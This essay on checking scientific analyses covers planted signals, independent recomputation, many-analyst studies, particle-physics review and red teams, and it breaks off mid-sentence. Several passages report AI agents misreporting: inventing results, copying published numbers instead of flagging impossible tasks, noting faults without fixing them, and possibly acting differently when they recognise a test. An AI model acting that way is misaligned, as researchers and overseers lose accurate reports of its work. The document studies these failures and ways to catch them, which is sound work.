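Twenty trials are enough to reveal a badly broken analysis. Even if all of them succeed, they cannot confirm that the false-alarm rate is below 5%, but two hundred can. The first row applies to a single success, such as the Big Dog or LZ's artificial event.

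The miss rate also depends on the size of the planted effect. *A search for gravitational waves associated with the August 2006 timing glitch* (2010) planted signals of increasing strength to find the level at which the software detected 90% of them. The plan for the classifier experiment requires a measured gain of at least 0.5 points, so it would miss a true gain of 0.5 points about half the time. Given the spread between seeds, it would detect a true gain of about 0.7 points 90% of the time. A planted gain of one point is therefore fairly easy to detect, and the program should also test smaller gains.

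The stage at which the program shuffles or plants also matters. These trials reuse the same 20 training runs, so they test the scoring and statistics but not the training code. To test that as well, the program could train the old schedule under both labels with different seeds, but every trial would then need 20 new runs. In the study that counted human DNA as bacteria, shuffling the cancer types before the adjustment that leaked them would have exposed the leak, because the classifiers would probably have predicted even the false labels better than chance. If the researchers had shuffled them after the adjustment, accuracy would have dropped to chance and the analysis would have looked sound.

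### Faults that nobody planted

A planted error tests only for faults that someone has imagined. LUX's artificial events resembled the dark matter signals that the team expected, so they could not reveal the two groups of faulty events that the team noticed after removing the artificial ones. An agent that designs its own tests has the same problem, because its tests will probably miss the faults it overlooked in its analysis. Another model or a person could plant some of the errors, and any bug found later in real work could become a new test.

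An agent may also behave differently if it recognises a test. A gain of exactly one point or a file called "shuffled" could give the test away, and the agent might then check its work more carefully than usual. Frozen code cannot react this way, so the procedure starts only after the agent has finished. This means it tests only the code, not decisions such as which data to exclude or when to stop looking for bugs. LIGO's planted signal in 2010 could test its scientists' decisions because they had to treat the signal as possibly real.

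To test an agent's decisions, its operator could mix complete artificial tasks with real ones, vary the size of the planted effects and include some tasks with no effect. The agent could know that such tests exist, as LIGO's scientists did, but not which tasks are tests. The operator would need a reliable record of every test to keep artificial findings out of the literature and to help confirm real ones. When LIGO detected its first real signal in 2015, the four people who could have planted a fake one denied doing so, but the physicist Marco Drago suspected that their denials might be part of a test.

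## Independent recomputation and many analyses of the same data

Recomputing a result, unlike planting a signal, does not require researchers to guess which fault to look for, because any disagreement between two calculations is a reason to investigate. They can rerun the original code, write new code from the paper's description, or give the data and question to other analysts who choose their own methods.

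| Procedure | What stays the same | What a different result can reveal | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning the code | Data, method, code | Missing files, misprints, results that depend on one computer | Any error in the code itself |
| Writing new code from the paper | Data, described method | Coding slips, steps missing from the paper | Faults in the data, a poor method |
| Letting analysts choose the method | Data, question | How far the result depends on the method | Faults in the data, assumptions in common |

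Rerunning Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet would have given −0.1% every time, because its formula left out five countries.

### Rerunning the original code

*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* gave agents 221 tasks from 54 papers. Except for ten tasks with missing data or code, the researchers kept only results that came out the same in three of their own runs, so a wrong answer was the agent's fault. Claude Code got 93.4% of the tasks right and Codex 62.1%. Much of the difference came from code that did not run on a new machine because it needed missing packages or pointed to folders on the original author's computer. Claude Code fixed all of these problems, while Codex produced no answer for 17.8% of the tasks.

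Agents did much worse in *REPRO-Bench* (2025), where they had to judge how reproducible a paper was. The best existing agent was right 21.4% of the time, and an agent built for the task reached 36.6%. Progress in agents explains only part of the gap, because the tasks also differ.

A successful rerun does not show that the code is right. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams and gave them published studies with known coding errors. The organisers had already reproduced the selected results, so the studies would have passed a rerun despite their errors. Each team had seven hours to reproduce the results, look for errors and propose further checks. AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT as they liked, while AI-led teams had to work through it, without reading the paper, data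 or code themselves.

| Type of team | Teams | Reproduced the results | Major errors found per team | Minor errors found per team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 33 | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| AI-assisted | 35 | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| AI-led | 35 | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

The experiment took place in 2024 with GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so the 37% doesn't show how well current agents would do. The comparison between the other two groups is more informative. They reproduced results about equally often, but AI-assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors, meaning errors that could affect a study's claims. The reason is unclear. AI-assisted teams that used ChatGPT less did not find more errors than those that used it more, which is evidence against over-reliance as the explanation.

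### Writing new code from the paper

Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, tested whether agents could rebuild an analysis without the original code. They used 48 papers in economics and political science that human researchers had already reproduced. A language model extracted each paper's methods and blanked out the numbers in its tables. The agent received the extracted methods, the empty tables and the data, and had to write code to fill in the tables.

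Across seven combinations of language model and agent software, the agents' coefficients had the same sign as the published ones in 78% to 91% of cases. Guessing "positive" every time would have been right in 68% of cases. The best combination's coefficients were within 2% of the published ones 43% of the time, and inside the published 95% confidence intervals over 80% of the time. These figures exclude the almost one-fifth of coefficients that the agents failed to produce.

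The most common cause of a mismatch was a gap or mistake in the paper's description, followed by errors by the agent. In one study, the data coded Democrats as 200, but the paper did not mention this, and an agent assumed the code was 100. A language model classified the causes, so the exact proportions are uncertain. But Alizadeh and colleagues also found that missing details caused mismatches when their agents tried to reproduce 72 coefficients from the paper behind the immigration question. With the original code, the agents matched the coefficients exactly and found a misprint, where a coefficient had two significance stars but should have had one according to the table's key. Without the code, exact matches were much rarer, partly because the paper did not explain how to treat the value 999,996, which stood for "no answer" in the income data.

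The same agent can also produce different results when it repeats an analysis. When Kohler and colleagues ran two agents three times on 20 papers, the overall quality of most tables hardly changed, but about half of the individual coefficients differed significantly between runs. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) used six language models to make 480 attempts at one analysis of government appointments in a Canadian province. Estimates could differ even between runs with identical settings and output randomness set to zero. Most runs found no significant relationship, but the estimated slope varied in size and sign. The differences tended to arise during data preparation, for example in how the models sorted records or handled missing values.

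A single failed recomputation by an agent is weak evidence that the original result is wrong. The agent should repeat the work several times and compare the calculations stage by stage, starting with the number of rows left after each cleaning step. The first stage where the calculations differ shows which choice or error to examine.

### Many analysts, human and artificial

When analysts choose their own methods, they can disagree without anyone having made a mistake. In a 2018 study, 29 teams analysed whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. In the immigration study described earlier, the 73 teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

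Such projects take months or years to organise. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) replaced the human teams with AI agents. They collected 4,946 analyses of three questions: the one about red cards, one about whether AI tools slow programmers down, and one about television news and political views. For each question, all agents had to estimate the same quantity. Another language model read the full log of each run and rejected about a third of the runs for faults such as invented results. In pilot runs on the red-card data, some agents had reported the published finding from memory instead of analysing the data.

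The remaining analyses still disagreed, in some cases about the direction of the effect. The share of analyses that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher when the prompt encouraged p-hacking than when it called the hypothesis implausible. Calling the hypothesis plausible rather than implausible made only a modest difference, closer to what Alizadeh and colleagues found with a stated belief than to what Miao and colleagues found.

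Bertran, Fogliato and Wu also used their agents to check a single published analysis, by one human team in the red-card study. They gave the agents the team's documented method and let them fill in whatever it left open. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's own estimate, so the undocumented choices did not matter much for this analysis. A wide spread would have shown that the description omitted something important.

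But twenty runs of an agent are not equivalent to twenty human teams. Alizadeh and colleagues compared the statistical models in the immigration study by the proportion of methodological choices they shared. Two models from human teams typically shared about 45% of their choices, while two from Codex typically shared 70%. Claude Code's models varied about as much as the human teams' models, but they shared more choices with Codex's models (55%) than with the human teams' (38%). Both agents also used a narrower range of countries. Eastern Europe was included in 5% to 10% of their runs, compared with 25% of the human teams.

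### How unusual a reported result is

A reader who sees one result needs to know where it falls among the results that other reasonable analyses would give. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would give a claim at least as extreme as the reported one. A statistician calculating a p-value holds the analysis fixed and imagines new data. For an m-value, the data are fixed and the analysis varies. If t₀ is the reported result and T is the result of an analysis picked at random from the plausible ones, then

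m = 2 × the smaller of P(T ≤ t₀) and P(T ≥ t₀)

The factor of two allows for equally unusual results in the other direction, as in an ordinary two-sided test.

To estimate m-values for the immigration question, Miao and colleagues combined the models fitted by their pro- and anti-immigration agents with those fitted by 20 more agents that had no stated belief. They removed unusable results and any analysis that an AI reviewer judged seriously flawed, which left 4,392 of about 6,000. They then found where each published result fell among these. For example, one human team had reported a strong negative effect (z = −12.2), which had an m-value of 0.03, meaning that only about 1.5% of the agents' analyses, or roughly 66, gave a result that low. The whole set cost about $100 to produce and can be used to assess any published claim about the same question and data.

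The central 95% of the agents' z statistics ran from −5.3 to 2.9, so reasonable analyses of this survey can produce a strongly significant negative effect or a significant positive one. Of 897 analyses by 42 human teams, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had picked at random from the agents' set. The excess was larger among statistically significant results, where 40% of the human results had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents'.

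Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting. That may be right, but the m-value depends on which analyses the agents produce and which of those the reviewer accepts. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of statistical model that no agent had used. If human researchers consider a wider range of methods than the agents do, too many of their results will look extreme even without selective reporting.

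The m-value also depends on the reviewer's standards. If 100 of the 4,392 analyses give results at least as low as a reported result, that result has an m-value of 0.046. If a stricter reviewer removed 1,000 analyses from the middle of the range, the m-value would rise to 0.059, and the result would no longer count as unusual at the 0.05 threshold.

As a check, Miao and colleagues built a second set of analyses with Codex. The two sets agreed on whether the m-value was below 0.05 for 93% of the human results, compared with about 77% expected for unrelated classifications with the same share of low values. They also ranked the human results very similarly, but this is less informative because two sets with the same centre would produce much the same ranking even if one were far wider. Codex and Claude Code also share some tendencies, so their agreement does not show that either covers the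 analyses human experts would consider plausible.

A low m-value also doesn't prove that an analysis is wrong. The analysis may be unusual because it accounts for a problem that the others don't. Among studies that relied on the same faulty counts of microbial DNA, a correct analysis would have looked extreme.

### Errors that every checker misses

Software engineers faced the same problem when they tried to make critical programs more reliable. In an approach called N-version programming, they had several teams write the same program independently, ran all the versions together, and used the majority result. This works well if different programmers make different mistakes.

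Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared their output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

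The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst was right 99% of the time. But two or more failed together in 1,255 cases. If the programs had failed independently, each at its observed rate, there would have been only about 127 such cases. As many as eight programs failed on the same case. About half of the 45 faults Knight and Leveson found were in more than one program.

Copying is unlikely to explain the shared faults, because the ones examined occurred at both universities. Some problems were hard for everyone in the same way. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by testing whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of the two cases. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers.

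The programs were small and written by students, and Knight and Leveson rejected independence only for this problem. They concluded that engineers who assume independence overestimate the benefit of several versions, not that several versions are useless. Their warning has become relevant again. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out that cost used to be the main obstacle to writing many versions, and that language models have greatly reduced it.

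A simple model shows how much common-cause errors matter. Suppose that each of five checkers misses 30% of the errors in a piece of work. If they miss errors independently, all five miss the same one with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. Now suppose that a fifth of each checker's misses are errors that no checker can see. These make up 0.2 × 30%, or 6%, of all errors. Each checker misses another 24% independently, out of the remaining 94%, so the probability that all five miss an error is

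0.06 + 0.94 × (0.24 ÷ 0.94)⁵ = 0.061

or about 6%, which is 25 times as high as with independent checkers. The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of checkers.

| Checkers | Errors that all miss, if independent | Errors that all miss, if a fifth of misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 12.1% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 6.1% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 6.0% |

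Adding more checkers of the same kind hardly helps after the third, but adding one that tends to miss different errors helps far more. If a sixth checker also missed 30% of errors, but independently of the other five, the share that every checker missed would fall from 6.1% to 1.8%. For a research agent, such a checker could be a person, a different type of test, or a program that does not use a language model. A second language model may also help, but the overlap between Claude Code's and Codex's choices suggests that it would not be fully independent of the first.

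The proportion of one fifth is an assumption. A team could estimate the real figure by planting errors in finished work and counting those that no checker catches. Out of 200 planted errors, five independent checkers would all miss an average of 0.5, while five checkers with this much overlap would all miss about 12. The planted errors would need to resemble real ones.

### Checkers who know the expected answer

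Checkers who know the result can also miss the same errors. The agents in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* normally worked without the published paper they were trying to reproduce. When the researchers supplied it, the agents did slightly better overall, but much worse on the ten tasks that were impossible because data or code was missing. Without the paper, Claude Code and Codex recognised all ten as impossible. With it, Codex recognised 90%, while Claude Code recognised only 63.3% and often copied the published number instead. Claude Code's score on these tasks also fell, to 70%, when the agents were given a confirmatory prompt, but they had the paper then too, which is enough to explain Claude Code's drop. Kohler and colleagues removed all results from their agents' instructions because agents in early versions had often copied them.

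Even a paper's title may give an agent too much information. On an older set of 28 social science papers, Claude Code and Codex both got every task right when they could see the titles and authors' names. After the researchers removed this information, Claude Code's accuracy fell to 88.9% and Codex's to 76.5%.

Klein and Roodman think redundant analyses catch mistakes well but prevent bias less directly than blinding does. Researchers can combine the two, as the teams behind the Fermilab muon measurement did.

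A similar arrangement would work in the invented classifier experiment. A second agent, running on a different language model, receives the analysis plan and the images, but not the first agent's code or any scores. It writes its own code for training and scoring. The separate program compares the two results while the secret offset still hides the true gain, and reports only how far apart they are. If they differ by more than random variation between training runs can explain, both agents look for the cause before anyone sees the true gain. This would probably have exposed the incorrectly resized baseline images, because the second agent would have written its own resizing code. It would not expose wrong labels in the test images, because both agents would use the same labels.

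## Layers of internal review before release

In particle physics, several groups jointly decide whether a result is ready to publish. CMS and ATLAS, two experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, each have more than 3,000 members, most of whom are listed as authors on every paper from their experiment. Members of each experiment therefore review one another's work before submitting it to a journal.

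### From proposal to journal

The table follows a result through internal review at CMS, using the rules CMS described in 2011 and its account of blinding. Where CMS gives no times, the table uses times from CDF, an older experiment at Fermilab. Conveners are the physicists who lead working groups on topics such as the Higgs boson.

| Layer | What it sees | What it can block | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
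| Working group and conveners | Regular talks, then the full documentation | The start of the analysis, and its "pre-approval" | Documents available a week before the pre-approval meeting |
| Review committee, usually three people | The analysis and the authors' answers to questions | Approval | Weeks for a single hard question at CDF |
| Sign-off before unblinding | Results outside the hidden region, usually from two independent teams | Looking at the hidden data | Varies |
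| Approval meeting | Frozen documentation and a talk | Release of the result | Two weeks' notice |
| Whole collaboration | The draft paper | Submission, until the authors have dealt with comments | Two weeks per draft at CDF |
| Final reading | The finished paper | Submission | 48 hours at CDF |

ATLAS works similarly but circulates each draft twice. Its spokesperson, who leads the collaboration, makes the final check and is ultimately responsible for scientific quality, according to *A continuous integration and web framework in support of the ATLAS Publication* (Araque Espinosa, Baldi Levcovitz and colleagues, 2020).

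Dividing the work provides some of the protection. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (Junk and Lyons, 2020) describes separate groups that calibrate the detector, for example by working out how accurately it measures electrons. Each group supplies the same calibration to everyone, so an analysis team cannot adjust it to suit its own result. Many collaborations also have a statistics committee, which teams should consult before they start.

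### What reviewers find

Junk and Lyons report that internal review often catches simple mistakes, such as a missing calibration factor, as well as selection cuts that a team adjusted after looking at the data. If reviewers discover that a team tuned its cuts to enlarge the result, the team has to replace the data it used for tuning with new data.

The physicist John Conway describes one such review at CDF, of a search for Higgs bosons, in *Publishing in Large Collaborations*. The internal reviewers' questions led to weeks of further analysis, during which the team found a software bug. Fixing the bug hardly changed the result, but the team repeated the last stage of the analysis and presented it for approval twice more. About a year passed between the first draft and submission to a journal, partly because the authors were busy with other things.

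Reviews can go faster, as one did for an early ATLAS paper. According to ATLAS e-News, a three-person committee met daily to follow the work of about fifteen analysts. The paper's editorial board also wrote the final text because the analysts were short of time, so the board ended up reviewing its own writing.

The collaborations' published descriptions do not include counts of the errors each layer catches, so how much each one contributes is unclear. ATLAS (2020) called its approval process "long and sometimes painful" and was looking for steps to drop. The last layers may be the weakest at finding errors in the physics, since their reviewers see a polished paper. One group's comment template, in CERN's *CMG Journal Club procedure for institutional CWR reviews*, concentrates on clarifying the analysis and improving the presentation.

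CMS is confident that no journal would reject a paper that passes its review. Junk and Lyons are more cautious, noting that outside referees sometimes find problems that thousands of authors missed, and that a collaboration can fall into groupthink by repeating the same arguments to itself. Members who still disagree at the end can remove their names from the paper, which warns readers but does not stop publication.

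### Neutrinos that seemed faster than light

In September 2011 OPERA, an experiment at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, announced that neutrinos from CERN, 730 km away, had arrived about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. The collaboration put the significance at 6 sigma, or about a one-in-a-billion chance of a statistical fluke, according to Physics World's *Doubts grow over superluminal neutrino result*. That figure does not measure the chance that a clock was faulty.

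Some OPERA members did not sign the preprint. One of them, Caren Hagner, who led the Hamburg group, wanted more checks before OPERA submitted the paper to a journal. "There are so many things that people outside can't check," she told Physics World.

In October CERN sent OPERA a week of neutrinos in short, well-separated bunches to test whether the longer pulses in the original data had misled the analysis. The neutrinos still seemed too fast, which appeared to strengthen the claim, as the blog Science 2.0 reported. But the repeat relied on the same timing equipment, so any fault in it would have affected both results.

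On 22 February 2012 OPERA disclosed two such faults. One involved an oscillator used to time events, and the other involved the connection of an optical fibre that carried the GPS signal to the main clock, according to the statement reproduced in Science in the net's *Slow Neutrinos?*. They shifted the result in opposite directions. Correcting both removed the effect, according to a summary on the website of the Swiss university EPFL. In March ICARUS, a rival experiment in the same laboratory, measured a normal speed.

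The dissenting members of OPERA had asked for the right remedy, but their refusal to sign did not prevent the announcement. Careful reading of the paper would not have helped much either, because the fault was in a cable. The collaboration found it by checking its own equipment, five months after the announcement. The Christian Science Monitor's *Head of 'faster-than-light' neutrinos team resigns* notes that OPERA had at least asked outsiders to test the result. ICARUS did so.

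The collaboration held its leaders to account only afterwards. The spokesperson and the physics coordinator resigned in late March after votes of no confidence, according to Scientific American's *Embattled 'Faster-than-Light' Neutrino Experiment Leaders Step Down*. One group leader told Physics World that 55% had voted against the spokesperson, short of the 67% a formal motion required.

### An anomaly that LHCb reversed

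LHCb, another experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, reversed one of its own results in 2022. The standard theory predicts that electrons and muons behave alike apart from the effects of their different masses, a principle called lepton universality. To test it, LHCb compared how often a B meson decays into a kaon and two muons with how often it decays into a kaon and two electrons. The ratio should be very close to 1. In March 2021 the collaboration reported 0.846, 3.1 sigma below the prediction.

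In December 2022 LHCb replaced this with a new analysis of the same collisions. The new ratio was 0.949, with an uncertainty of about 0.05, which is consistent with 1. The earlier analysis had underestimated how often the detector mistook other particles, such as pions, for electrons. These misidentified particles had inflated the electron count and so lowered the ratio.

Before the first release, the team had tested its method on a much more common decay, for which physicists knew that the ratio is 1, and obtained 0.981 ± 0.020. This was a good test of how efficiently the detector recorded electrons and muons. But real electrons are so plentiful in that decay that a few false ones hardly matter, so the test could not reveal the problem in the rare decay.

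The reviews before the 2021 release therefore missed the error, probably because the most obvious check had succeeded. A later analysis within the collaboration caught it by measuring this ratio together with a related one and applying stricter rules for identifying electrons. It also helped that physicists require 5 sigma before they claim a discovery, so LHCb had not claimed one. OPERA's 6-sigma result passed that threshold but was wrong for reasons unrelated to chance.

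### Reviewer agents with different instructions

JFC, the system Moreno and colleagues built to analyse collider data, copies this kind of review with AI agents. At the most important stages, several reviewer agents examine the work and an arbiter agent decides whether it can proceed.

One reviewer plays the part of a senior physicist from outside the team. It sees only the user's request and the work under review, not the methods guide, the checklists or any earlier feedback, so that it judges the physics rather than compliance with JFC's rules. A second reviewer checks the work against those rules line by line. It also asks what a competing group would have done that these agents did not. Other reviewers suggest improvements, check references and inspect the layout.

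An additional reviewer runs programmed checks on the numbers and plots. Ten faults count as red flags, including a negative number of events, a fit that did not converge and an efficiency above 100%. The arbiter can settle disagreements between reviewers but may not downgrade a red flag. This is sensible because a fault such as an efficiency above 100% needs no debate, but the rule does not help with errors that produce plausible numbers.

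The arbiter can pass the work, send it back for repair or refer it to a person. If it sends the work back, the agents have to deal with every blocking fault before they can continue. Most stages pass after one or two rounds.

The reviewers caught an overstated claim in the analysis of particle emissions in electron–positron collisions. The first draft said that the data excluded standard simulation programs "at high significance". The reviewers traced the claim to an oversimplified treatment of uncertainties shared by many data points, and the final version does not include it.

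Suppose that 20 data points each lie 1.5 standard deviations above a simulation. If their errors are independent, χ² is 20 × 1.5², or 45, and chance would produce a mismatch that large only about once in 900 tries. If all 20 points share a single error, they count as a single 1.5-sigma deviation, which chance would produce about once in seven tries.

The agents' main weakness was that they listed most of their serious errors as limitations in their own reports but did not always correct them. Moreno and colleagues call this "correct diagnosis but deferred treatment" and describe it as the most characteristic feature of the agents' work. Some repairs would have required another study of similar size, and JFC cannot make agents carry one out. Fei and colleagues saw the same pattern in other research agents.

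The amount of review also varies between stages. After the agents see the full result, it goes through only the rule-checking reviewer and the programmed checks until the agents write the final report, which goes to the whole panel. An agent revised the background in the Higgs analysis after seeing the full result but before writing the final report. A change made after unblinding needs more scrutiny than one made before, so the full panel should see it immediately.

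Moreno and colleagues chose the panel by judgement and did not test other combinations, so it is unclear which reviewers are worth keeping. The reviewers all ran on the same language model, so they may miss the same errors.

### When no agent is responsible for the whole

Adding reviewers can also make each agent less likely to act. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which a manager divided a programming task among eight coders. All the agents ran on Claude models.

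In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and it cost $4,000 to treat a patient and $500 to discharge one. Treating just 27 of the 28, the fewest that would meet the 95% target, and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents had to choose between safety and cost. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for programs written by teams than for those written by single agents.

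Srinivasan and colleagues tried six forms of review. Dedicated reviewers, the other coders or the manager had to approve each piece of work, with either ordinary instructions or instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. None reliably closed the gap. Naming one coder safety lead, responsible for the finished program and allowed to change any part of it, worked better, especially when the manager also wrote a safety specification.

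The table shows the average gain in safety score over an ordinary team, in percentage points. The second task was to recommend news articles while avoiding misinformation.

| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead alone made no clear difference in the news task, so it is not a dependable remedy. The combination helped in both tasks.

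The main reason for the gap in the sepsis task seems to be diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice missed cases or try to fix them. After Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for these three behaviours, the single agent's advantage fell from 24.1 points to 3.9. The adjustment cannot prove that the behaviours caused the gap, because the researchers observed them and did not assign them. It also explained little of the gap in the news task and left out the teams with reviewers, so it cannot show why review failed.

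These teams wrote software rather than testing hypotheses, but JFC's unrepaired faults look similar. A research team could make one agent responsible for whether the final conclusion holds and let it change any part of the analysis. That agent would then have a stake in the work, so a different reviewer should approve it. The program that controls unblinding could keep the result hidden until the agents have fixed each serious fault or a person has accepted it in writing.

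### A person who reads only the summary

The physicist who approves unblinding in JFC receives the summary, the checklist, the 10% results, the arbiter's verdict and a list of the remaining lesser faults. The full files are also available, but the report alone is meant to be 50–100 pages long, so a busy reader may stop at the summary.

A summary gives a reviewer enough information to stop an analysis with a failed check or an absurd result. It is much less useful for catching a fault that the agents missed, because the summary shows that fault as a pass. The Higgs analysis passed this review even though its fit left out the agents' own measurement of the top-quark background. It is unclear whether the physicist read more than the summary, but a line saying that the background model had passed its tests would not have revealed the omission.

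The summary would be more trustworthy if an ordinary program compiled it from the logs and listed every unresolved fault, every failed attempt and every measurement left out of the fit. The physicist could then pick two of the seven checklist items at random and trace them back to the code and data. If one item is a false pass, the physicist has only a 29% chance of picking it. But if the agents make the same kind of mistake in every analysis, repeating this check over five analyses has a 1 − (5/7)⁵, or 81%, chance of catching it at least once, provided the physicist recognises the fault.

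## Red teams appointed to attack a result

A red team looks for what is wrong with a result. Its job is narrower than that of reviewers in a large collaboration, who decide whether a result is good enough to release. FORRT's *Red Teams*, an entry in an open-science glossary, traces the name to military exercises in which a red team attacks and a blue team defends.

A scientific red team is paid for finding errors in a study and gets its data and code. Ideally, the team starts work when the study begins, while the researchers can still change the design and before they have defended any result in public. Journal referees, by contrast, usually work unpaid, read a finished manuscript, and also judge whether it is new or important.

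### A paid attack on a psychology study

In 2020 the psychologist Nicholas Coles and three co-authors offered a red team a manuscript that they were about to submit. Their study tested whether smiling makes people happier by itself, or because someone has told them that it will. *The Red Team Challenge (Part 3)* (Lakens and Tiokhin, 2020) reports that 22 people answered a public call, and the organisers picked five at random to cover five areas of expertise, including statistics and computational reproducibility. Each received $200, full access to the materials, data and code, and three weeks to report errors. They spent about 12 hours each, according to *Successful test with ‘red team’ for criticism on research plan*, an article in Cursor, Eindhoven University of Technology's news site.

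The red team sent in 107 reports. Ruben Arslan, a psychologist acting as neutral arbiter, found 18 distinct critical issues among them and classed five as major. Each major issue led to a $100 donation to charity and each minor one to a donation of $10 or $20, for a total of $660. With the stipends, the exercise cost $1,660, or about $330 per major issue.

One important fault was that the people instructing participants knew the study's purpose, which could have influenced the outcome. Reanalysis could not fix that, so Coles and his co-authors postponed submission and ran another study. A red team appointed before data collection could have spared them the extra study, but the organisers had wanted a quick test of the idea.

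Lakens and Tiokhin conclude only that red teaming "can be done". Nobody gave the same manuscript to ordinary referees, so it is unclear how many of the five major errors they would have missed.

The stipend mattered more than the donations, which the red team members did not find very motivating. Arslan had earlier offered rewards for errors in his own papers, but if nobody claims such a bounty, it may just be that nobody opened the files. As he points out in *Get your research project reviewed by the red team* (2020), a bounty probably brings in only people who have found an error, whereas with a stipend the author knows how many people have looked.

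### Errors in published papers

ERROR, a programme at the University of Bern, has paid people to check highly cited psychology papers since 2024. Reviewers earn up to 1,000 Swiss francs per paper, plus a bonus that grows with the seriousness of the errors, up to 2,500 francs, according to Nature Careers' *Cash for catching scientific errors*. Authors receive 250 francs for sharing their data and answering questions, and another 250 if the reviewer finds only minor errors or none.

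The neuroscientist Russell Poldrack carried out the first review, of a 2018 paper by Jan Wessel that included a survey of earlier studies. Poldrack checked 10% of those studies and found only minor errors, such as miscopied values. Wessel then had his trainees recheck all the studies. The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* reports that they found more mistakes and introduced some new ones. Using a simulation, Wessel estimated a 96% chance that at least one error remained.

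A later ERROR review found a major error in a 2018 paper by Hehman and colleagues. The paper had reported that police killed Black people disproportionately often in regions where white residents showed more implicit racial prejudice, even after allowing for demographics. Its statistical model did not properly account for the Black share of the population. In a corrected model, the link with prejudice was no longer significant, but a link with stereotypes about Black people and weapons remained. The reviewer recommended that Hehman and colleagues seek a correction, but ERROR cannot force them to.

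ERROR's founders plan about 100 reviews over four years. They had published four by July 2025, according to *The ERROR project* by Malte Elson, one of the founders. The main obstacle is that they need the authors' consent, partly because only the authors can supply the data and code. In August 2024, only 17 authors had agreed, out of 134 selected papers. One major error in four reviews is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 1% to 81%. Authors who consent are also probably more confident in their work than those who do not reply.

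Checking after publication also means that others may already have relied on the error. Jané and Mvududu (2026) introduce a similar initiative for medicine in *Detecting errors, fabrication, and misconduct in clinical trials*. Its first two audits identified 139 violations of research integrity, and 26 clinical guidelines had already cited the flawed trials.

### The case for attacking every claim an agent makes

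*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) argues that agents make red teaming both more necessary and more practical. When an agent writes software, it can run each version against tests, and every failure rules out a wrong program. An agent that analyses existing data has no such test. Trying another model or another way of cleaning the data usually adds plausible explanations instead of eliminating them. Only an experiment designed to distinguish between the explanations can eliminate the wrong ones.

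They therefore propose that a claim should count only if it comes with a serious attempt to refute it. Researchers used to skip such attempts because they took time. An agent that can produce an analysis quickly can attempt a refutation just as quickly, so there is less excuse for leaving it out. Journals would require a runnable package with each paper, and reviewers would use their own agents to try to refute its main claim. Even a claim that survives reanalysis would remain a hypothesis until an experiment confirmed it.

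Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same American health survey. They told agent A to find that people with more vitamin D are less depressed, and agent B to find no association. Agent A reported that an extra 10 nmol/L of vitamin D was associated with a score 0.045 points lower on a 27-point depression scale (95% interval −0.068 to −0.023), while agent B found no significant association.

The example is weaker than it looks. In the same units, agent B's estimate was +0.005, with an interval from −0.050 to 0.060. That interval includes agent A's estimate, so the two results hardly conflict. Agent B's analysis was too imprecise to detect such a small effect. The agents also didn't have to search for their analyses. Agent A's instructions were to use the survey's weights and adjust for income and education, among other things, while agent B's were to ignore the survey design and adjust for little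 more than age and sex.

Fa and Culjak also ran no falsification experiment, so they demonstrate the problem but not the remedy. Agent B, whose task was to make an association disappear, comes closest to a red team. It shows how a bad attack can succeed, because almost any effect stops being significant if the attacker chooses a noisy enough analysis.

Their point about cost holds for reanalysis but not for most experiments. Depressed people may spend less time in the sun, and no reanalysis of a single survey can rule that out. A clinical trial could, but agents have not made trials cheap. Fa and Culjak accept this and hope automated laboratories will change it. In machine learning, an agent can already run the decisive experiment itself, because that only requires training another model.

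### Adding up evidence from many tests

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called POPPER. Fa and Culjak cite it as evidence that their standard is feasible. POPPER starts from a hypothesis, such as that the gene ZAP70 regulates production of the immune protein interleukin-2. One agent proposes a consequence of the hypothesis that could be checked against data. A language model assesses whether the test is relevant, and another agent runs it and returns a p-value.

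If an agent runs five independent tests at the 10% level, it has a 41% chance of at least one false positive. POPPER avoids this by converting each p-value into an e-value,
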